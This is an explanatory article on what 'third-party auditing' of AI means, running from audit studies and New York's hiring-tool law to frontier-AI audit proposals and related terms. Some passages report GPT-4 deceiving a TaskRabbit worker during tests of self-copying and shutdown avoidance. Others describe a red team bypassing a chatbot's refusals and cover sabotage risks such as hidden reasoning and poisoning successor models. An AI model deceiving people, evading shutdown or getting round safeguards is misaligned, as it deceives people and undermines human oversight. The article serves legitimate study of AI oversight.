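# "Third-party auditing" of AI: the history of the term and how it differs from evaluation, red-teaming, assurance, certification and verification

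## How the word "audit" came to be applied to algorithms

In a third-party audit of artificial intelligence (AI), someone independent of both the developer and the customer examines an AI system or the organisation behind it. An auditor systematically gathers evidence, compares it with stated claims or criteria, and reports a conclusion. Companies, regulators and researchers now use the phrase "third-party audit" for work as different as a statistical test of a hiring tool and an outside inspection of a company that builds the most capable AI models.

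The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" describe how close the auditor is to the company being audited. In a first-party audit the company examines itself, and in a third-party audit someone independent examines it. Definitions of a second-party audit vary. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an audit by a contractual counterparty, such as a customer, or by someone the counterparty hires, usually to check that a supplier has kept to its contract. A broader definition also includes audits by consultants whom a developer hires to act for it. Some people would call those consultants third parties, so the label "third-party" alone does not show who paid the auditor.

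The word "audit" refers to two older practices. Accountants audit a company's books against accounting rules, with the company's cooperation. Social scientists run audit studies, field experiments that test for discrimination by sending out matched testers or applications that differ in one trait, such as race. The first audits of algorithms grew out of audit studies.

### The audit study

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014). In the simplest kind, the correspondence test, researchers write two résumés with equal education and experience, put the name "Emily" on one and "Lakisha" on the other, send them to employers, and count the replies. Because the résumés are equivalent and employers receive them at random,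 a gap in reply rates points to the name as the cause.

In-person audits use human testers who ask for a mortgage or apply for a job face to face. Researchers can use them to study situations that can't be tested by letter, but they are less rigorous, because two people always differ in more than one trait and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it.

Audit studies of landlords are done without informed consent, because landlords who knew they were being studied would behave differently. The studies also waste the time of landlords who don't discriminate. Researchers have tolerated both problems because the evidence matters and courts use it. A typical study estimates how common discrimination is across many landlords, not whether a particular landlord discriminates.

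### Auditing a platform from outside

Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this method to internet platforms. Their first example was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system. Employees tuned its search rankings to favour the airline's own flights, and in 1984 a US regulator responded by requiring reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Search engines and video sites faced no such rule in 2014, so outsiders would have to find out for themselves how these sites ranked results.

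Applying audits to algorithms changed the method. Landlords are numerous and individually unimportant, but Google held as much as 98% of the search market in some countries, so an audit of search engines is in effect an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues expected powerful companies to resist such audits, which they compared to investigative reporting. They also admitted that some of their five audit designs stretched the meaning of the word "audit".

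A code audit requires access to the algorithm's code. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers, although vetted experts could read it in confidence. Reading the code may still not reveal much, because harmful behaviour may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Expert programmers who had studied the published part of Reddit's ranking code still publicly disagreed about what it did.

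In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what a platform showed them, or ask them to share their searches and results. The method does not disturb the platform and can reveal patterns in real use. It cannot easily show causes, because researchers do not assign users to groups at random, and people misremember what they did online.

In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated queries and records the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. The method suits public information but, again, lacks random assignment. In 2014 it also put researchers at risk of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law.

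The sock-puppet audit most closely resembles the original audit study. The researcher uses programs to pose as users whose profiles differ in a chosen trait, which isolates that trait's effect. Fake accounts carry the same legal risk as scraping, and the platform can also complain that false data harmed it.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit despite its cost. In this design, paid or volunteer humans do what the sock puppets would have done. Their reason was largely legal, since the law might treat a program that used a website as an intruder but was unlikely to treat a person hired to do the same thing that way.

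Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, had already run an audit of this general kind. Searches for her own name had brought up advertisements suggesting that she had an arrest record, which she did not. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney 2013), she chose 63 first names given mostly to black or mostly to white babies, drawn largely from earlier studies of names and hiring. She collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names, searched for each on google.com and the news site reuters.com in the autumn of 2012, and recorded the advertisements.

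Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records, used the word "arrest" in some of its advertisements and neutral wording in others. On reuters.com, the word appeared in 60% of its advertisements for black-identifying names (291 of 488) and 48% of those for white-identifying names (308 of 638). A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. On google.com, where Sweeney also counted the word "criminal", the shares were 92% and 80%, but the white-identifying group had only 66 advertisements.

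Sweeney's audit established a pattern but not its cause, because she had no access to Google's or Instant Checkmate's systems. Instant Checkmate maintained that it had given Google the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first names. If so, Google's own system may have learned the difference from the public's behaviour.

She needed neither company's consent. Of the designs on Sandvig's list, only the code audit requires it. She also had no agreed standard for advertising, so she borrowed one from US employment law, under which a practice comes under suspicion if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of another's. On reuters.com, neutral advertisements appeared for 40% of the black-identifying names and 52% of the white-identifying names, a ratio of 77%, which would have failed the test in an employment case. Sandvig and colleagues ended their paper by noting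 that financial auditors compare a company with accepted standards of practice, and that no such standard existed for algorithms either.

### From field experiment to inspection

Six years later, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written by a team mostly from Google, applied the word to companies' reviews of their own systems. The paper adopted a definition from the IEEE, an engineering standards body, which calls an audit an "independent evaluation of conformance" of software to regulations, standards, plans or procedures. Unlike the earlier use of the word, this definition mentions neither discrimination nor experiments, only a comparison between a product and a written expectation.

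Their framework, called SMACTR, has five stages. The auditors first scope the product by reviewing its intended use and likely social impact. Next, they map the people and systems involved and begin a list of ways the product could fail. They then collect the documents that describe its data and models. The last two stages are testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents that together make up the audit report. In a hypothetical audit of a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, the early stages reveal that the product would exclude some people with autism and people from cultures with other conventions about smiling.

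An outsider, in this framework, is an investigator at another organisation who can usually test only a model's outputs, and usually only after release. Employees can see training data and unfinished models, and can stop a launch. But because they work for the company, they lack the independence that the IEEE definition lists first. In the absence of universal standards, Raji and colleagues also use the company's own AI principles as the audit criteria.

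*Outsider Oversight*, published two years later and also led by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, took up that weakness. It similarly says that audits "evaluate performance relative to expected behavior", but its test for an outsider is stricter, requiring that the auditor have no employment or contractual tie to the company. The paper notes that investigations by academics, journalists and non-profit groups do not conventionally count as audits. By these standards, Sweeney was an outsider but had not carried out an audit. The consulting firm ORCAA did carry out an audit in the conventional sense, but it was not an outsider because HireVue, a seller of automated job interviews, had hired it. ORCAA reviewed the documentation of a single HireVue assessment without independently evaluating the data or models, and HireVue made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results.

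Raji and colleagues concluded that a third-party audit can amount to a first-party audit if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards. To prevent this, they proposed that an oversight board set rules for auditors, who would need accreditation and would ideally be chosen or paid by a regulator or common fund. Vetted auditors would get controlled access to systems and file their reports in a registry. They would also let journalists, law firms and public interest groups serve as auditors, as well as academics.

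### New York City's bias audit

New York City had by then put a much more limited version into law. The city enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021, and its rules took effect on July 5, 2023, according to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must obtain a "bias audit" of the tool within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates.

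The central measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1.00 |
| B | 150 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80 |
| C | 50 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60 |

Under the federal "four-fifths rule", the rule of thumb that Sweeney borrowed, group C's ratio of 0.60 would count as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer that publishes that ratio has met its duty to audit, though other discrimination laws still apply.

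*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the auditor as an expert with no financial stake in the company or the outcome. That excludes the employer's own staff, but the employer being audited still chooses and hires the auditor. Most employers also lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's training data or the workings of the model.

Few audits appeared. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to fall under it. The paper calls this uncertainty "null compliance". The city keeps no public register, so for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025)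 spent hundreds of hours searching. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The New York State Comptroller's official review was harsher, judging the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025, as the law firm DLA Piper recounts in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also placed test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It has since gained money and staff, and by November 2026 its new commissioner had made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, according to *Don’t Try This in New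 York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale.

Even with better enforcement, the law would require auditors to measure bias only by sex, race and ethnicity, not by age or disability. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors may also omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. For tools that give scores, the rate in the formula is the share of each group above the median score. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked at the audit firm Holistic AI, argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if men have all of the top twenty scores and the employer interviews only twenty people.

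Missing data can matter more than either omission. Suppose the example had 50 more applicants, all from group B, who had not stated their group. If the tool had rejected them all, group B's selection rate would be 36 ÷ 200 = 0.18 and its impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. If the tool had selected them all, the rate would be 86 ÷ 200 = 0.43, the highest of the three, so group B's ratio would rise to 1.00 and group A's would fall to 0.30 ÷ 0.43 = 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues ran a similar calculation on the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues thought that case unlikely, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Even without adjusting for missing data, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

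The rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. They let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even though employers set different cut-off scores. A company can therefore publish a valid bias audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring.

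## What is audited: from hiring tools to AI companies and catastrophic risk

New York's bias audit examines only the outcomes of one hiring tool, using a measure that anyone with the data can recompute. By late 2026, legislators and the White House were using the word "audit" for outside examinations of AI companies themselves, including their management and the models that only their own staff use. This change took about six years, and different people were asking for the audit at each stage.

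### Developers' claims

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by a large group of researchers led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, proposed ways to turn such promises into "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, a promise never to train on customers' messages is a verifiable claim, but a promise to respect privacy is too vague to be one.

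Third-party auditing was one of the paper's ten recommendations. An independent auditor could read confidential records and publish only a conclusion, so a company could back up a claim without revealing its secrets. The paper left the question of how to conduct and fund such audits to a task force it proposed.

Here the auditor checks a system, or how the company built it, against the developer's own claims. The researchers focused on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, so discrimination became one of four subjects. An auditor has little to check when a company makes few claims.

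### Dangerous capabilities

An auditor can assess a hiring tool by counting whom it selects. That method does not suit a general-purpose model, which has no single job, and it could not measure the risk of the disasters that worried some developers by 2023, because they had not happened. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups, proposed testing what a model was capable of instead.

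"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, manipulation, helping someone acquire weapons, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself to other computers. Some tests would look for these capabilities, and others for a tendency to use them harmfully. The paper argued that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued goals its developers had not intended. It defined extreme harm as being on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers would run the tests themselves and also give access to external auditors, whose findings would inform decisions about training and releasing models.

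OpenAI had already tried something similar before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, when it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model was ineffective at these tasks, although in one exercise it told a TaskRabbit worker that it had poor eyesight, to get help with a CAPTCHA. ARC tested early versions of the model and could not train them further for these tasks, so its result did not settle what the released version could do.

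No law required ARC's test, and nobody had agreed on a pass mark. OpenAI chose the tester and decided what to do with the result. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that independent experts would carry out part of their security testing before release.

### The whole company

Brundage later left OpenAI, and in January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of the companies building the most capable, or "frontier", AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published that month, sets out AVERI's case for auditing companies as well as models. It warns against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole.

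A model that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack can still be dangerous if thieves can copy it and strip out its safeguards, or if the company's own staff use a version without them. Brundage and colleagues trace risk to the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The auditors they propose would test models, but also interview staff, read governance records and examine how the company allocates its computing power.

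These auditors would still check a company's claims, as in the 2020 proposal, but they would also assess the company against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Where regulations or accepted practices exist, auditors could therefore assess even a company that claims little. The paper covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

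In practice, most outside assessments in early 2026 still relied on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers granted deeper access, they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

### What laws and agreements require

Meanwhile, legislators were deciding whether to make audits compulsory. California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. In August the bill still had a section on independent third-party audits, and Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) lists that section among the bill's provisions. The enacted law requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but does not require them to hire an auditor.

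*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that the state will catch only fairly egregious violations without outside verification. It also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for the framework, so a company could lawfully commit to doing almost nothing. An audit would fix only the first problem, since an auditor who checks a company against a framework that requires almost nothing will find that it complies.

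New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three states' measures that requires third-party audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper. By early June 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed the bill and the firm expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon.

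The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none. The external evaluator measures the model, while the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the arrangement is closer to Shevlane's proposal than to AVERI's.

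US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. On July 23 they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in committee according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create two examinations with different criteria (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

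A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire a third party for a yearly "compliance audit". The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially followed its own published framework, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for the framework, which would partly address the complaint about SB 53.

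A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough. If a company promised one weak test and ran it, it could pass the compliance audit on that point, but the IVO could still find the test inadequate.

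The bill defines "good enough" as risk mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. On a simple expected-value reading, a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, so a model with expected benefits of $200 million would pass. The definition gives no method for weighing deaths against economic benefits. Regulators would set minimum requirements for assessments, and each IVO would propose its own metrics when it applied for a licence.

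The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any deficiencies, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether those plans were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

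The White House took a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The plan had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By that date, each company is also to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

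The companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards for those controls are due on January 31, 2027. Each company will also aim to convene an independent board committee by then to review compliance. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

| Text and status | Word used | Object | Criterion | Examiner | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
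| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | "Assess" | Catastrophic risks and safeguards | Developer's own framework | Third parties, if the developer uses them | No duty to hire an auditor; fines for breaking other duties |
| New York RAISE Act; amended March 2026, takes effect January 2027 | "Assess" | Much as in California | Developer's own framework | Much as in California | No duty to hire an auditor; fines for breaking other duties |
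| Illinois SB 315; through the legislature, signature expected as of June 2026 | "Audit" | Large frontier developer | Rules built around a published safety framework | Independent third party | Capped fines |
| EU Code of Practice; published July 2025, voluntary | "Evaluation" | Models with systemic risk | Developer's own risk thresholds | Independent external evaluator, with exceptions | Evidence of compliance with the AI Act, which carries fines |
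| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit; in House committee | "Audit" | Large developer's conduct and internal controls | Developer's framework, subject to federal minimums | Independent third party | Published summary; fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment; in House committee | "Assessment" | Very large developer's framework, governance and safeguards | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed IVO | Recommended corrections; the same fines; possible emergency order |
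| White House accord; signed September 2026, voluntary | "Audit" | Company's safety controls | Company's internal standards, due January 31, 2027 | External auditor, hired by December 31, 2026 | No legal penalty |

In most of these texts, the developer writes much of the standard that the examiner applies. The IVO assessment is the clearest exception, and its backers object to calling it an audit.

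### Audit or crash test?

The June draft of the federal bill would have had IVOs perform "audits and assessments", and DLA Piper called the scheme "a form of third-party audit". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, also called the IVO reviews audits and saw them as expanding the Illinois requirement. These lawyers and policy analysts gave most weight to the requirement that a company submit to regular outside examination.

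Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted the IVO model for two years, rejects the comparison. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says an IVO does "real evaluation, not a transparency audit". An IVO examines the models with its own tools, much as a safety laboratory crashes a car instead of reading the manufacturer's paperwork. A firm that is good at checking records could do much of a compliance audit, but it could not test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

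The July text moved towards Fathom's vocabulary by calling the IVO's work an "assessment" and keeping "audit" for the yearly check of compliance. The two still overlap, because a developer's summary of an IVO assessment must include the IVO's finding on whether the company followed its framework. The FRONTIER Act defines an assessment as a review of the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, which is broader than a crash test. The IVO would probably test models as part of this review, because it would have access to the company's systems and would need a plan with benchmarks and methods.

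Fathom's own legislation in California has been described as both certification and auditing. In April 2025, the law firm Pillsbury's *California SB813 AI Development Certification* described the first version of SB 813 as a certification scheme that could help developers defend themselves in court. That October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described Fathom's plan as a certification regime with voluntary testing panels. A later version of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, defines an IVO as an "AI auditor" that a state agency has designated for its expertise.

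California's legislature passed the Fathom-sponsored SB 813 on August 30, 2026, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors in September, CIO Dive reported. The state has until January 1, 2028, to set out how organisations can become IVOs. Virginia has ordered a study of the IVO model, and Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot.

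AVERI does not object to the older word, "auditing". Its US policy director, Nat Purser, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) avoids the dispute over terms by using "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI.

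Fathom is right that checking whether a company kept its promises differs from checking whether its product is safe. But an IVO's work would still be an audit in the broad sense, because the IVO would gather evidence, compare it with a legal standard and sign a conclusion. The two checks are better described as an audit of compliance and an audit of adequacy.

### Larger risks and everyday harms

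Supporters of the wider audit argue, with good reason, that auditors have to examine safeguards in advance, because nobody can wait for a series of catastrophes to calculate a rate. Many of those safeguards are invisible from outside the company, and some apply to models the public never uses. Fathom concludes that participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, but prefers a voluntary system for other harms to people and property.

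That division leaves out much of what algorithm audits were first meant to find. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million applicants from one ethnic group would not qualify. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the June draft did not mention discrimination or bias, and attributed the omission to Republican hostility to the subject.

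Brundage's two papers also show the change. Fairness was one of the four subjects in 2020, whereas the 2026 paper concentrates on "safety and security". It still covers more than the federal bill does, including false medical information and AI that facilitates self-harm, but its summary of the risks does not name discrimination.

The two kinds of audit can legally coexist. The June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models but not state laws on using them, so New York's rules for employers would probably have survived. Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono have drafted an AI Civil Rights Act that would require several kinds of third-party audit and send the results to the Federal Trade Commission, according to another instalment of IAPP's *A view from DC*.

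The two may still compete for auditors. Brundage and colleagues list the supply of auditors among the most urgent problems, and the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report on whether there are enough IVOs to meet demand. If qualified auditors are scarce, a law that requires only catastrophic-risk audits will draw them towards that work.

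## What an auditor does: audit, evaluation, red-teaming, verification, assurance and certification

Whether AI has enough qualified auditors depends on what counts as an audit. Outsiders already test models, attack them and read developers' internal reports, and people call all of this auditing. Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, that "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" risk losing their meaning because people use them interchangeably. Companies, regulators and the public then expect different things from the same exercise.

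### Six terms and five questions

An evaluator measures or describes a property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as how often a chatbot gives correct medical advice. A red team attacks a system to find failures, without following a fixed checklist. A verifier checks whether one specific claim is true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

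An auditor may do all three, but must also compare the findings with stated claims or criteria and report a conclusion. A certifier formally attests that a product, process or organisation meets a specified standard.

Assurance is a result as well as an activity. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines it as the product of practices that can give people "justified confidence" that a system works in a trustworthy way and as claimed.

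| Term | Who acts | What they examine | Criterion | Evidence | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone, including the developer | A property of a model, system or organisation | None needed | Tests and analysis | A measurement or description |
| Red-teaming | People acting as attackers, inside or outside the company | Weaknesses in a system or its safeguards | None needed | Attempted attacks | Examples of failures |
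| Verification | Anyone with access to the relevant records | One specific claim or commitment | The claim itself | Logs, records, repeated tests | True, false or unconfirmed |
| Audit | A qualified examiner, who must be independent if the audit is "third-party" | A system, an organisation or both | Claims, policies, laws or standards | Records, interviews and tests | A reported conclusion |
| Certification | A certification body | A product, process or organisation | A specified standard | Results of tests or audits | A certificate |
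| Assurance | Everyone who supplies evidence | Whatever someone needs to rely on | The claim that the system is trustworthy | Any of the above | Justified confidence, or reasons to withhold it |

The main difference between an audit and an evaluation is the criterion. New York's bias audit has no pass mark, so by this table it is closer to an independent evaluation.

### Where the definitions conflict

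NTIA defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process "against transparent criteria", and uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term. Brundage and colleagues instead use "assessment" as the umbrella term for both evaluation and verification, and treat an audit as a particularly systematic assessment that may involve both. The two schemes differ only in terminology, since the examiner's work is the same under either.

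NTIA also calls an audit broader than a "conformity assessment", which demonstrates that something fulfils specified requirements. Certification depends on such a demonstration. Under NTIA's definition, an auditor may instead judge a system's general trustworthiness, even on points where the developer has claimed nothing. A reader can therefore infer from a certificate that there was a requirement to meet, but not from the bare statement that a company "had an audit".

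The definitions also differ on independence. NTIA acknowledges that companies can audit their own systems but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) accepts internal audits, and counts work as "third-party" as long as the examiners come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include an employee from another department, while the test in *Outsider Oversight* would exclude even a hired consultant. A reader who doesn't know which definition applies can't tell whether the examiner was free to criticise the company.

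Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University also distinguish most sharply between audit and assurance. An audit, as they use the word, concerns a system's outcomes, mostly happens after deployment, and is relatively punitive because the auditor looks for what is wrong. Assurance covers both the outcomes and the process that produced them, continues throughout the system's life, and is meant to help the developer improve. They treat audits as one major element of assurance.

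Their own assurance process includes interviews with everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. The examiner scores the system against a table of good practices and writes a report with recommendations. They tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but this early test only checked whether people could use the process and whether it found problems. It could not show that better processes cause better outcomes.

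Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers call much of this auditing. The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would include continuous monitoring, so Kim and colleagues would call them assurance. Whether the examiner means to punish or to help is largely a matter of connotation, although it may affect how willingly a company cooperates. It matters more whether the examiner looked at the process. If a hiring tool treated groups equally last year, that result alone is no reason to think its owner would notice a change this year.

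Bogen suggests describing an exercise by its goals, scope and independence instead of relying on its label. Scope ranges from an open-ended search for possible harms to a specific test with a set metric, with structured reviews of known types of harm and focused studies of one harm in between. Independence ranges from self-assessment to outsiders who face no limits on what they investigate or how they describe their findings. Scope and independence vary separately, so both a company assessing itself and an independent group can run anything from a broad search to a specific test.

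"Red-teaming" can mean different kinds of testing, so a company that announces only that it has "red-teamed" a model has not revealed which kind it did. Some red teams look for harms that nobody has thought of, which calls for a varied group of testers who are free to explore. Others test whether a known safeguard works, which may call for specialists and a fixed protocol.

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Using the word "audit" loosely makes that easier, because a company asked for an audit can choose the least demanding activity that anyone calls an audit.

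### One claim, six activities

To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer gives its chatbot 1,000 prompts that ask for harmful help. The chatbot refuses 990, and the developer announces that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests.

The developer has already carried out an **evaluation**. If the prompts were a random sample of the harmful requests that users send, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate would run from about 98.2% to 99.5%. But if the developer wrote the prompts itself, that interval would not account for the difference between its prompts and real ones. An outside evaluator could write new prompts or break down the existing result by subject. The breakdown could show, for example, that the model refused all 900 requests for help with fraud but only 90 of 100 requests for help with weapons, even though its overall refusal rate was 99%.

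**Verification** would be narrower. A verifier would read the logs, check that the developer tested the version it later released, and look for responses counted as refusals in which the model had helped. If everything matched, the verifier could confirm that the model refused 990 of the 1,000 prompts, but not the developer's announcement, which is also a prediction about future requests.

A **red team** would look for a way past the model's refusals. Suppose it finds a phrase that makes the model answer a weapons question it had previously refused. This does not refute the 99% figure, since a prompt chosen because it worked doesn't show how often the model refuses on average. Adding the prompt to the developer's test would lower the figure only to 98.9%, or 990 refusals in 1,001 prompts.

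The bypass may defeat a different claim, that the model is safe to release because nobody can use it to get help with weapons. A high average was weak support for that claim because attackers can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once. Once an attacker finds a phrase that works reliably, others can copy it.

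The safety claim might still hold if the phrase worked only once, if the model's answer was useless, or if another safeguard would have stopped the attacker. A red team that finds no bypass has shown only that its members failed to find one in the time they had.

An **audit** compares these findings with a standard. Suppose the company's policy promises a refusal rate of at least 99% for every dangerous subject and a new test after every update. An auditor could check the logs and the breakdown by subject, interview staff, and find that the company had skipped the test after two of its last five updates. The auditor would report that the headline figure was accurate but that the company had broken its policy by refusing too few weapons requests and by skipping tests.

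**Certification** could produce a more favourable result from the same facts. If a certifier's standard required only an overall refusal rate of 98% across all subjects, the model could receive a certificate despite its 90% rate on weapons. A buyer would get a simple answer but would have to read the standard to learn what it meant. An update to the model could also make the certificate out of date.

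A hospital deciding whether to use the chatbot would want **assurance**, which it would have to draw from all of this work. The evidence would justify some confidence that the model refuses most straightforward requests for harmful help, but little confidence that it could stop a determined attacker. An assurance team like the one Kim and colleagues propose could also have started earlier, asked who chose the prompts, and recommended more questions about weapons before the release.

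### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In practice, an examination often combines several of these activities. METR, a research non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, has repeatedly examined Anthropic's models and the company's reports about them. It has variously called this work "evaluation", "review" and "assessment".

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. It relied on three general claims about the model Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. The report also considered nine ways a model might cause such harm, such as poisoning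 the training data of its successors.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal critique, samples of test data and other private evidence. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that no training had quietly reduced the model's relevant capabilities.

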